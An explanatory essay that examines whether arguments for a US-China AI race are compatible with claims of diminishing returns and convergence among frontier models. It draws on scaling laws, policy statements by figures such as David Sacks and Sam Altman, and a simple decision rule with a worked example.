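# Can the AI race argument and the diminishing-returns argument both be true?

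## What are the two arguments, and who makes them?

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The main competitors are a few American and Chinese firms, backed by their governments. People who want faster AI development often argue that whoever leads will gain an advantage that others cannot undo. Two other claims, sometimes made in the same circles, are that progress at the top is slowing and that the leading models have become about equally good. If the best models are barely improving, or if everyone will soon have them, it is not obvious why anyone should hurry.

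### Frontier models, scaling and leads

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and computer code and can then write, answer questions and carry out tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The public frontier includes only released models, so it can lag behind the true frontier. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, its latest model, Axios reported in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

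Scaling means improving models by spending more on computing power ("compute") and data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, appeals to "scaling laws" in its policy paper *2028* (2026). Under these laws, performance improves predictably as compute and data grow. Predictable gains can still be small, and the "returns to scaling" are how much capability a given increase in compute and data adds.

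A lead is the time, in months, between one developer reaching a capability and a rival matching it. For the rival, the same interval is a lag. David Sacks, then the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, estimated America's lead in a television interview in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1. He said that R1 was comparable to OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier, and concluded that America had "somewhere between a three and six month lead" (Fox News, *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). Subtracting release dates gives a rough estimate, because "comparable" depends on which tests one picks and release dates leave out the time a model spends inside the laboratory.

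The capability gap is the difference in ability between two developers' best models at a given time. The same four-month lag means a wider gap when progress is faster. Lags also vary by skill. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both can be true, because skill at coding web pages is poor evidence of skill at breaking into computers.

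Moonshot also planned to publish K3's weights, the numbers set during its training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, alter and run an open-weight model. Publishing weights is the most direct form of diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others.

### What David Sacks said in 2025 and 2026

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks published a post on X, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduces in full in *David Sacks is correct*. He argued against the prediction of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves every rival behind and quickly becomes a godlike superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which should be impossible once a take-off is under way. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks"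 scenario* took his main point to be that domination by a single model now looked far-fetched.

He then said he did not mean to deny the progress, and that he saw "strong improvement in quality, usability, and price/performance" across the top companies. He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, which "helps America win the AI race", but he did not name them (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). He also cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

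Sacks combined the call to win the AI race with a claim of convergence, meaning that the gaps between leading developers are small. He did not claim flattening, meaning that frontier progress is slowing over calendar time. The closest he came was calling AGI overhyped. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Calling it overhyped is different from claiming flattening, because someone can think AGI is far away and still think models are moving toward it quickly.

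He kept warning about the race in 2026. At Davos in January, he worried that 1,200 different state AI laws could make the United States lose it, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*. In June, after leaving his post as AI czar, he wrote of Trump's pro-innovation strategy: "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." He also still did not think AI progress was flattening. In an interview covered in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, as "at the level of a cyber weapon".

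On July 17, the day after Kimi K3's release, Sacks called it "concerning" that a Chinese model had for the first time taken the top spot on Frontend Code Arena, a coding leaderboard. Sacks, who was by then co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, blamed bans on new data centers and the push for federal pre-approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* also reports that he still expected America to win if it kept to the president's approach.

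Sacks treated clustering as good news in August 2025 and as alarming news eleven months later, after a Chinese company had joined the cluster. Five American companies running level leave the United States ahead, but it loses that lead if a Chinese company catches up with them. His position is coherent if the race is between countries, but he still needs to explain what the winning country gets. The prize usually comes from a rapid take-off, which he had rejected, and his August post names no other. His July statement praised a "pro-export" vision, so he may have had world markets in mind.

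### The race argument

Racing means spending more, or accepting more risk, to reach a capability before a rival does. The general argument for it has four premises.

1. A decisive capability is reachable. Somebody can build, soon enough to matter, an AI system that would shift the balance between rivals.
2. The first to reach it gains lastingly. The benefit survives the rivals' attempts to catch up, or prevents them from catching up.
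3. Faster effort raises the chance of being first.
4. The gain exceeds the cost and the added risk.

If all four hold, an actor that can race should do so. The argument depends heavily on the word "decisive", and the strongest meaning of that word comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a set of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

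Mateusz, who quotes that definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, splits the argument a little differently, into four claims. The first is that AI could in principle give a superpower such an advantage. The second is that the United States could get there soon enough to justify the investment. The third is that it would be good if the United States got there first, and the fourth is that trying is its best option even if rivals react. He observes that people usually argue about the fourth and leave the others as background assumptions.

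The clause about rivals reacting makes premise 4 much harder to satisfy than a budget calculation would suggest. A rival that sees the effort may start its own, or attack before it is too late. The winner can then end up worse off than if neither had raced. Advocates commonly answer that China would race anyway. As of early 2025, Mateusz found little support for the strong form of this claim, because the Chinese leadership treated AI as one major priority among many, and wanting to lead in a technology is different from seeking world domination. The advocates' answer is stronger if the prize is smaller than domination, because then wanting to lead is enough of a motive to race.

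Advocates of the race argument disagree about how much the winner would gain. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described a smaller gain in his May 2025 Senate testimony, which appears in *'It's missing something'* (2025). He said the race will be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, and that an established leader is "difficult to supplant". His version hardly needs premise 1, because today's models would be enough if the customers who adopt them stay.

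Anthropic's paper is the fullest recent statement, and its position falls between those two. The company wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects capabilities to accelerate because scaling continues and AI increasingly helps to build AI. But it cautions that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line where one side wins for good. Much of its program addresses premise 3 by slowing China down, through tighter export controls on chips and measures against distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on the outputs of another laboratory's model. On premise 4, it argues that a large lead is safer because a close contest would push companies to release models with fewer checks.

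Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from the policies it recommends, which is a reason to check its premises, not to dismiss them. It disagrees sharply with Sacks about what racing requires. In June 2026 it proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, which is close to the kind of control Sacks thinks will lose the race.

### The flattening argument and the convergence claim

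Opponents of racing often start from the premise that more effort now buys less. Set out in the same way, their argument runs:

1. Each further increase in compute, data or money adds less capability than earlier increases did.
2. Neither faster-growing spending nor new methods will make up the difference.
3. Frontier progress therefore slows, and may stall short of any decisive capability.
4. Extra effort at the frontier therefore buys too little to justify its cost.

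Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, defended the first step in his 2025 New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.* He wrote that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company, had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. This compares two models from one developer, and "moderately" is his own estimate. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted the first step in 2024 without going on to the third. Benzinga reported that he thought traditional scaling had plateaued, but also that he described the field as "back in the age of wonder and discovery". He still expected discoveries, so he had not conceded the second premise.

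Convergence is a claim about how close developers are to one another, however fast their models are improving. The research organization METR estimates the length of programming task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its figure was five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and seventeen minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later. If every major developer had made the same gain over the same months, their models would have converged completely while improving enormously. Conversely, one company could be far ahead with a model that had stopped improving, which would be flattening without convergence.

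Those figures come from Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a reply to articles in *New Scientist*, *The New Yorker* and the *Financial Times* that treated GPT-5 as a sign of slowdown. The reply also explains why people confuse the two claims. Reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. When several companies release strong models almost every month, each new one beats the best alternative by only a little, so rapid progress across the industry looks like no progress.

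The two claims also weaken different premises of the race argument. Flattening, if it goes far enough, removes premise 1, because nobody reaches the decisive capability. Convergence threatens premise 2, because others soon catch up with whoever gets there first. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society argues from convergence. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that the case for a decisive lead assumes a clear finish line, a gap that chip controls can preserve and a winner-take-all market, and he doubts all three. He starts from much the same observation as Sacks and concludes that the contest has moved to adoption, where he thinks China is doing better. Marcus uses both claims. After Kimi K3, he wrote in *China has all but caught up* that the lack of a technical moat, a barrier that keeps competitors out, had produced the tie he predicted in January 2025. He now favors an international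 research effort modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### Racing and flattening within one coalition

The claims that seem most contradictory, that AI is a race and that its progress is flattening, are easier to find spread across a group of allies than in any one person's statements. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said on a podcast in November 2024 that six models were now on par with OpenAI's once-dominant GPT-3.5 and were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Observer (2024) noted that his firm was continuing to invest heavily in AI. Andreessen inferred the ceiling from the models' convergence. Taken literally, his comparison shows that other developers had caught up with where OpenAI was two years earlier. The next year he and his partner Ben Horowitz discussed the global race with China in a conversation with Sacks,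 which the firm republished as *Replay 2025* (2026), by Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues. Combining Andreessen's ceiling with Sacks's race would give a position that neither man stated in those 2024 and 2025 remarks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is another case where dates matter. In May 2023 he warned the Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let China or somebody else move faster. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he wrote in January 2025 that he was confident about how to build AGI, but by August was calling the term not useful. Dropping the term is weak evidence that he thought progress had slowed.

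Trump's allies also disagree with one another. Fortune (2026) described their quarrel in the days after Kimi K3's release. Sacks accused Anthropic of making the country less competitive with "woke lobotomized models". Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, called Dean Ball of OpenAI a "supreme idiot" for disputing Sacks's criticism, while the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan took a milder line.

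## What can "diminishing returns" mean, and which meaning conflicts with racing?

"Diminishing returns" usually means the first step of the flattening argument, that extra inputs add less and less capability. But people also use the phrase for other claims, so someone who hears that AI has reached diminishing returns might conclude that errors are getting harder to remove, that test scores are rising slowly, that progress slowed this year, that better models are hardly worth more money, or that everybody is catching up with the leader. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

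These meanings of "diminishing returns" also weaken the race argument in different ways. The race argument works only if a decisive capability is reachable soon, whoever reaches it first makes a lasting gain, faster effort raises the chance of being first, and that gain exceeds the cost and the added risk.

| What "diminishing returns" may mean | What it weakens in the race argument | What it leaves standing |
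|---|---|---|
| Prediction error falls ever more slowly per unit of compute | The gain exceeds the cost, because each step costs more | A decisive capability may still be reachable, and the first to get there may still gain lastingly |
| Benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of compute | The gain exceeds the cost, for the same reason | The same; a ceiling on a test is not a ceiling on ability |
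| Frontier progress per year is slowing | A decisive capability is reachable soon enough | Whoever does reach it first may still gain lastingly |
| Each extra unit of capability is worth less | The gain exceeds the cost, because the prize is smaller | Faster effort still raises the chance of being first |
| The gap between leader and follower is shrinking | The first to arrive gains lastingly | A decisive capability may still be reachable |

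### What ten times the compute buys

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its "loss" is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next, so loss measures prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and fitted a simple relation between the loss L and the training compute C. It holds if the developer enlarges the model and its data in step with the compute:

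L = (K / C)^0.05

K is a constant that depends on the text. The exponent is only 0.05, so multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.0, which means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 5%. With ten times the compute, the loss falls to 2.67 and the probability rises to about 7%. With a hundred times, the loss is 2.38 and the probability about 9%, and with a thousand times, they are 2.12 and about 12%. If the first model used one unit of compute, the first tenfold increase added nine units and the third added 900, yet the third reduced the loss by less. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the law over more than six orders of magnitude.

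Developers then found better recipes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports experiments with over 400 models, which showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and four times the data, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the law that follows from this recipe:

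L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor on the loss, because human text is partly unpredictable and no amount of compute changes that. Ten times the compute now cuts the removable part of the loss by 30%, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving that part takes roughly 90 times the compute. On the 2020 formula, halving the whole loss takes about a million times the compute. People quote the million because it sounds hopeless, but halving the whole loss would mean removing some error that nobody could remove.

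Under either formula, returns to compute diminished from the start. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a short post on the writer Gwern's website, points out that in current debates the phrase means doing worse than the known law predicts. Such a shortfall would be news, whereas the law has been public since 2020, and the companies that scaled fastest were the ones that believed in it.

### Why test scores flatten sooner than ability

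A benchmark score cannot pass 100%, so it flattens near the top even if the model keeps improving. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, once estimated that increasing a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. By its estimate, $1 billion would raise the rate to about 80%, and $1 trillion to only 90%. Users had already beaten those rates by using existing models more cleverly.

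Some writers interpret such curves as a limit on AI. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds one to two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, with a ceiling near 95%. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on the older MMLU test fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. It argues that this refutes the idea that AI could speed up its own improvement. But most of that fall occurred because models already answer most MMLU questions correctly, which leaves too little room to keep gaining 16 points a year.

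Fogelson and colleagues show how much the appearance of diminishing returns depends on the scale used to measure progress. A model that moves from 98% to 99% gains one point but halves its mistakes. Each halving of the error rate takes the same factor of compute, so progress measured in halvings does not slow as compute multiplies. METR uses a different measure, the length of task a model can complete. If a task consists of many steps and the model fails each step 1% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps. If it fails 0.5% of the time, that rises to about 138. Halving the error rate therefore adds almost nothing to the score on a nearly saturated test but doubles the length of task the model can handle.

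Combined scales are meant to avoid the ceilings of individual benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how to build one by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using methods that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. Fogelson and colleagues note that the resulting index closely tracks the logarithm of training compute. Returns still diminish, since each equal step on the index requires multiplying compute by the same factor, but the index has no built-in ceiling.

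### Poor returns and fast progress at the same time

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts how impressive scaling looks with how much compute it takes. GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times the compute of the one before, and people would expect to notice the effect of 70 times the resources in any other activity. Ord also inverts the 2020 formula to show that, if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute a developer needs grows as the 20th power of the accuracy it wants. Computer scientists rarely meet powers higher than three, and Ord writes that a problem with a power of 20 would rarely count as tractable.

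In Ord's account, better algorithms do not remove diminishing returns. By the estimates he uses, they divide the compute needed for any given result by about three each year, but they do not change the shape of the curve.

His resolution is that progress over time can be impressive while progress per dollar is poor. Frontier compute was growing about fourfold a year, and the threefold gain from algorithms brought effective growth to about twelvefold. When a quantity grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so any ability that follows the logarithm of compute improves steadily. Under the Chinchilla formula, twelvefold annual growth cuts the removable error by about a third every year. The slowly falling error and the logarithmic scores are therefore both compatible with fast progress as long as inputs grow exponentially.

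If two developers have equally good methods and effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a developer with twice its rival's compute is about three months ahead, and one with ten times the compute is about eleven months ahead. The exponent of the scaling law doesn't affect these lead times, because both developers are moving along the same curve. Steeply diminishing returns mean that a given lead in ability takes more compute, and they shrink the gap in ability at any moment, but extra effort can still help a developer reach a given ability first.

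This holds only for as long as the growth lasts, and it may not last. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute has grown about fivefold a year, a frontier training run costs around $500 million in compute, and the next generation may cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. If the investment does not bring in revenue, companies may cut it sharply, and progress would slow. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) similarly argues that hardware and software must keep getting more efficient, because each further gain takes more resources than the last.

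Better algorithms may not keep raising AI capability if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that past algorithmic progress has mostly favored very large training runs. Its appendix works through the extreme case, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. In that case, capability would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. The paper also offers a milder reading, that researchers developed methods for large runs because compute was growing and might have found others if it had not been.

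In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord forecast that scaling would become about half as important to AI progress, with little slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one in 2027 or later. That is a claim about progress per year, and it needs the extra premise that inputs will stop multiplying. Epoch AI measured no such slowdown after reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when its combined index began to climb by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models.

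### Altman's answer: the value grows faster than the cost

Sam Altman's essay *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, a month after Ord's, accepts the poor returns but draws the opposite conclusion. Altman's first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He adds that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

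Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies value by five, ten times the spending brings five times the value, so returns per dollar fall and at some point the next step loses money. If each unit multiplies value by ten, returns per dollar hold steady, and if it multiplies value by twenty, they double at every step. An exponential relation is therefore enough for Altman's conclusion, provided the multiplier is at least ten. If the relation is super-exponential, the multiplier keeps growing and eventually passes ten, but the essay doesn't establish when, and a company can run out of money first.

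Intelligence also has no natural unit, so a relation that is super-exponential on one scale can be ordinary on another. People can instead measure directly how value depends on resources, which doesn't require a scale for intelligence.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualized revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Both grew roughly tenfold. If the compute had caused the revenue, this would only just meet the break-even condition.

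Ord doubts that it did. Growing revenue may simply have paid for more compute, and he finds it suspicious that the two stayed in proportion while the industry changed its main way of using compute. Friar writes of the company's "ability to serve customers", which supports a more ordinary explanation. A company with ten times the customers needs about ten times the compute even if its model never improves.

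Experiments isolate the effect of better models more cleanly. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional tasks to over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of 13 models. Ten times the training compute cut the time per task by 6.3%. An earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found a 12.3% cut. Both effects are far smaller than a tenfold gain in value. On the later estimate, a thousandfold increase in compute would save about 18% of a worker's time.

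Merali's results on quality suggest why. The models' unaided work kept improving with compute, but the work people produced with their help did not improve from one generation of models to the next. People seem to have aimed only for work that was good enough. That limit would disappear if a model did the whole job. Merali also warns that the participants had only a chatbot with few tools, so the experiment may understate what AI agents are worth. Altman's essay is mostly about such agents, and he imagines a million of them working as junior software engineers. His claim about value could therefore hold for AI that replaces workers even if it fails for AI that assists them. CSET similarly suggests that relatively small gains may "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities.

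None of this yet gives anyone a reason to be first. Altman writes about value to society, and his second observation implies that what the leader sells at a premium this year will be cheap next year. He compares AI to the transistor, whose gains spread through the economy while few people think about the companies that make it. If he is right, he has a strong case that the gain exceeds the cost, but it may go mostly to customers.

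### From diminishing returns to convergence

The paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, all at MIT, goes further than Ord's essay. It derives convergence from the scaling law, which would turn an argument about cost into an argument that the leader's advantage won't last. They use "meek" for models trained on a small, fixed budget.

In the main example, two developers both start with $1,000 of compute. The leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the meek developer spends $1,000 each time. Both benefit from better chips, which yield 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The meek developer's effective compute thus grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. The gap between their losses after t years is:

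gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − A × (14^t × C₀)^−0.155

Here C₀ is the compute that both began with and A is the 1070 from the scaling law. The floor of 1.7 cancels because both models share it. The gap starts at zero and opens because the leader's error falls faster. But the leader soon has little removable error left, so its further gains shrink toward zero while the meek developer still has plenty to remove. With these numbers the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending some 340,000 times as much. With the gentler curve from 2020, the gap peaks after about ten years.

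The derivation assumes what Gundlach and colleagues call a fixed next-token objective. All the models learn to predict the same unchanging distribution of human text, so the leader runs out of things to learn and the others catch up. Gundlach and colleagues say that newer training methods may break this assumption. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successful attempts at solving problems, and other methods train it on data that models have generated. A model can then go beyond what human text contains. There is no known floor for it to approach, and a developer with more compute may learn skills that the meek developer's model never encounters. The difference between the two models' losses then no longer measures how far apart they are.

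This already seems to matter. On METR's measure, the length of task models could finish grew roughly fourfold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If errors per step fell only as fast as the next-token law predicts, a 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute would lengthen tasks only about 1.5-fold a year. Either errors per step do not follow next-token loss or, more plausibly, much of the gain came from other sources. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to the extra compute models use each time they run. He adds that reinforcement learning works mainly where a computer can check the answer, so any lasting lead from it might be confined to such fields.

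Even with the objective fixed, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Only a few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so mastering it barely improves a model's predictions. And in contests, rivals look for each other's weaknesses, so a slight advantage can lead to regular wins.

The model also gives both developers the same algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with older and newer designs. The largest advance, the switch to the transformer design that underlies today's language models, cut the compute needed about eightfold at a low standard of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. At very small scales, they suggest, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold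 at large scales. If the meek developer gets only that slower rate, about 1.35-fold a year, the gap after ten years is about 0.30, more than three times as large as with equal progress. This is a harsh test, since $1,000 buys far more compute than their smallest scale. The gap still closes eventually, but a lead that takes decades to close may be long enough to motivate a race.

The follow-up by Fogelson and colleagues, which shares all three authors with the meek models paper, limits the result further. A measure eventually shows convergence only if it has a ceiling or grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. In Altman's law of diminishing returns, intelligence grows with the logarithm itself, which is much faster. If the leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year and its rival's does not grow at all, the leader's advantage in intelligence grows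 by the same amount every year, without end. Altman's law therefore implies a widening gap whenever one side keeps outspending the other by a growing factor. Convergence among well-funded developers needs some other cause, such as similar budgets or copying.

The measure that matters depends on the use. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers, one who wants short pieces of code to be correct and one who wants to hand over ever longer projects. The first will eventually find the cheap model as good as the expensive one, but the second never will. Chess shows both patterns, since a cheap phone now beats the world champion while the strongest programs can still improve against one another. In a third case, the prize depends only on rank. A government contract for the best-scoring model goes to the leader even when the gap is too small for any user to notice.

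## Which combinations of beliefs make racing pay?

Being ahead can bring two kinds of reward, and slower progress or faster copying affects them differently. Gap value grows with the capability gap and fades as the gap closes, like the higher price a company can charge while its model is visibly better. A threshold prize goes to whoever first reaches a certain level, however small the margin. A government contract for the best-scoring model is a modest example, and Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would be the largest. A short formula can weigh both kinds of reward against the downsides of racing.

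### A decision rule for one actor

Suppose a company or government is deciding whether to race, and its rival will make the same effort either way. If racing would buy the actor a lead of L months, it pays when

v·g·L/d + q·P > c + r·C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | What each point of capability gap is worth to the actor per month |
| g | Frontier progress, in points per month |
| L | The lead that racing buys, in months |
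| d | The share of the lead that disappears each month |
| P | The value of the threshold prize |
| q | How much racing adds to the actor's chance of winning the prize |
| c | The money cost of racing |
| r | How much racing adds to the chance of a catastrophe |
| C | How bad the catastrophe would be for the actor |

The gap value is v·g·L/d. A rival that is L months behind stands where the frontier stood L months ago, so the gap is g × L points, and in the first month it is worth v·g·L. If a tenth of the lead disappears each month, the second month brings 0.9 times as much, the third 0.81 times, and so on:

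v·g·L × (1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + …) = v·g·L/d

The sum in brackets equals 1/d, so when d is 0.1, the fading lead is worth as much in total as ten months of the full lead.

Dividing by d has a counterpart in the economics of innovation. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two firms do research to cut their costs and the one behind can catch up partly by imitation. Easier imitation has the same effect on a firm's research as a higher interest rate, because both make the firm give less weight to later profits. In the simplest version of the model, once imitation is fast, research effort is roughly proportional to the extra profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the imitation rate. An impatient actor can likewise add its own monthly discount rate to d. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed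 of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a rate of 0.25% a month for AI companies, which hardly matters when a lead shrinks by 10% a month.

The rule assumes that leads decay, although some might reinforce themselves and grow. It also assumes that the rival does not respond, which probably makes racing look better than it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. In one benchmark, a firm that treats its rival's technology as fixed always overestimates the profit from continuing.

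### A worked example

As an example, let v be 10, g 1.2, L 6 and d 0.1, with value in arbitrary units. The pace of 1.2 points a month roughly matches Epoch AI's figure for reasoning models, but the other numbers in this example are invented. The lead is then 7.2 points wide and worth 72 in the first month and 720 in total. Suppose racing costs 200 in money and adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which the actor would lose 10,000, which is an expected loss of 100. Together these come to 300, which is less than 720, so racing pays.

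If progress flattens to 0.3 points a month, the same six-month lead is a gap of 1.8 points and is worth 180. If progress stays steep but rivals copy faster, so that the gap shrinks by 30% a month (d = 0.3), it halves in about two months instead of six and a half, and the lead is worth 240. If both happen, the lead is worth 60. Racing loses money in all three cases. It breaks even if progress slows to half a point a month or if the gap shrinks by 24% a month, with the other factor unchanged.

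A threshold prize worth 10,000 adds 500 to each case if racing raises the actor's chance of winning it by five percentage points. The totals become 1,220, 680, 740 and 560, so racing pays in all four. If the total cost doubles to 600, racing no longer pays in the case with both flattening and fast diffusion, which falls 40 short, but it still pays in the other three. Without the prize, only steep progress with slow diffusion can cover the doubled cost.

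Calling the first-mover advantage strong when there is a threshold prize and weak when there is only gap value gives eight combinations of beliefs:

| Frontier progress | Diffusion | First-mover advantage | Benefit | Does racing pay? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | Slow | Strong | 1,220 | Yes, even at double the cost | The gap is wide and lasting, and there is a prize as well |
| Steep | Slow | Weak | 720 | Yes, even at double the cost | A wide gap that takes months to close repays the cost by itself |
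| Steep | Fast | Strong | 740 | Yes, even at double the cost | Rivals soon close the gap, but the prize has already gone to the first to arrive |
| Steep | Fast | Weak | 240 | No | Rivals copy the gains before they repay the cost |
| Flattening | Slow | Strong | 680 | Yes, even at double the cost | The gap is narrow, and the prize supplies most of the benefit |
| Flattening | Slow | Weak | 180 | No | The lead lasts, but it is less than two points wide |
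| Flattening | Fast | Strong | 560 | Yes, but not at double the cost | Almost all of the benefit is the prize |
| Flattening | Fast | Weak | 60 | No | The gap is both narrow and brief |

Other numbers would change some verdicts. But flattening and fast diffusion would each still shrink the gap value, and together they would shrink it more than either would alone, while neither appears in q·P.

Whether racing pays also depends heavily on risk. With a money cost of 200 and a catastrophe as bad as the prize is good, racing stops paying in the best case once it adds more than 10.2 percentage points of risk. Under flattening and fast diffusion, the limit is 3.6 points even with the prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work) accepts a 15% risk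 of catastrophe that a pause would avoid. An added risk of that size would raise the total cost to 1,700, more than the benefit in any of the eight cases.

### Why it matters what slowed progress down

The example keeps the lead at six months while progress slows to a quarter of its pace. That fits only a slowdown in which each increase in compute adds less ability than before.

Progress can also slow because compute grows more slowly. If growth in effective compute falls from twelvefold to fourfold a year, a developer with twice its rival's compute has a six-month lead instead of a three-month one, because the rival takes longer to double its own compute. If ability follows the logarithm of compute, the lead in months grows by the same factor as progress slows, and the gap in ability points stays the same. This kind of slowdown doesn't reduce the value of the gap for a developer that can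 keep outspending its rival two to one.

A slowdown in AI progress is therefore a reason against racing for gap value if more compute no longer helps, but a slowdown caused by money or electricity running out is not, by itself, such a reason.

### Flattening delays a threshold prize

Late in 2024, when news reports described disappointing results from larger training runs, the blog Interconnected argued that a limit to scaling would make American export controls on advanced chips matter less, shift the competition between the United States and China toward applications, and ease tensions at least for a while. This is sound as an account of gap value, since better chips would then produce a smaller lead. But the expected easing of tensions also depended on a separate claim, that a scaling limit would put AGI much further away.

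The extra claim is necessary because a threshold prize doesn't depend on how fast a country is progressing when it crosses the threshold. If AI above a certain level could disable an opponent's defenses, the first country to reach that level would gain that ability, whether its progress came in leaps or small steps. With diminishing returns, every country would reach that level later, but the prize would be just as large.

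Delay still makes a prize less valuable to a firm without rivals. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, worked out how such a firm should spend on research toward a fixed prize. Its effort should rise as it nears the finish, and a bigger prize justifies more effort at every stage. A more distant finish justifies less effort at every stage before the last, because the firm has to wait longer for its reward.

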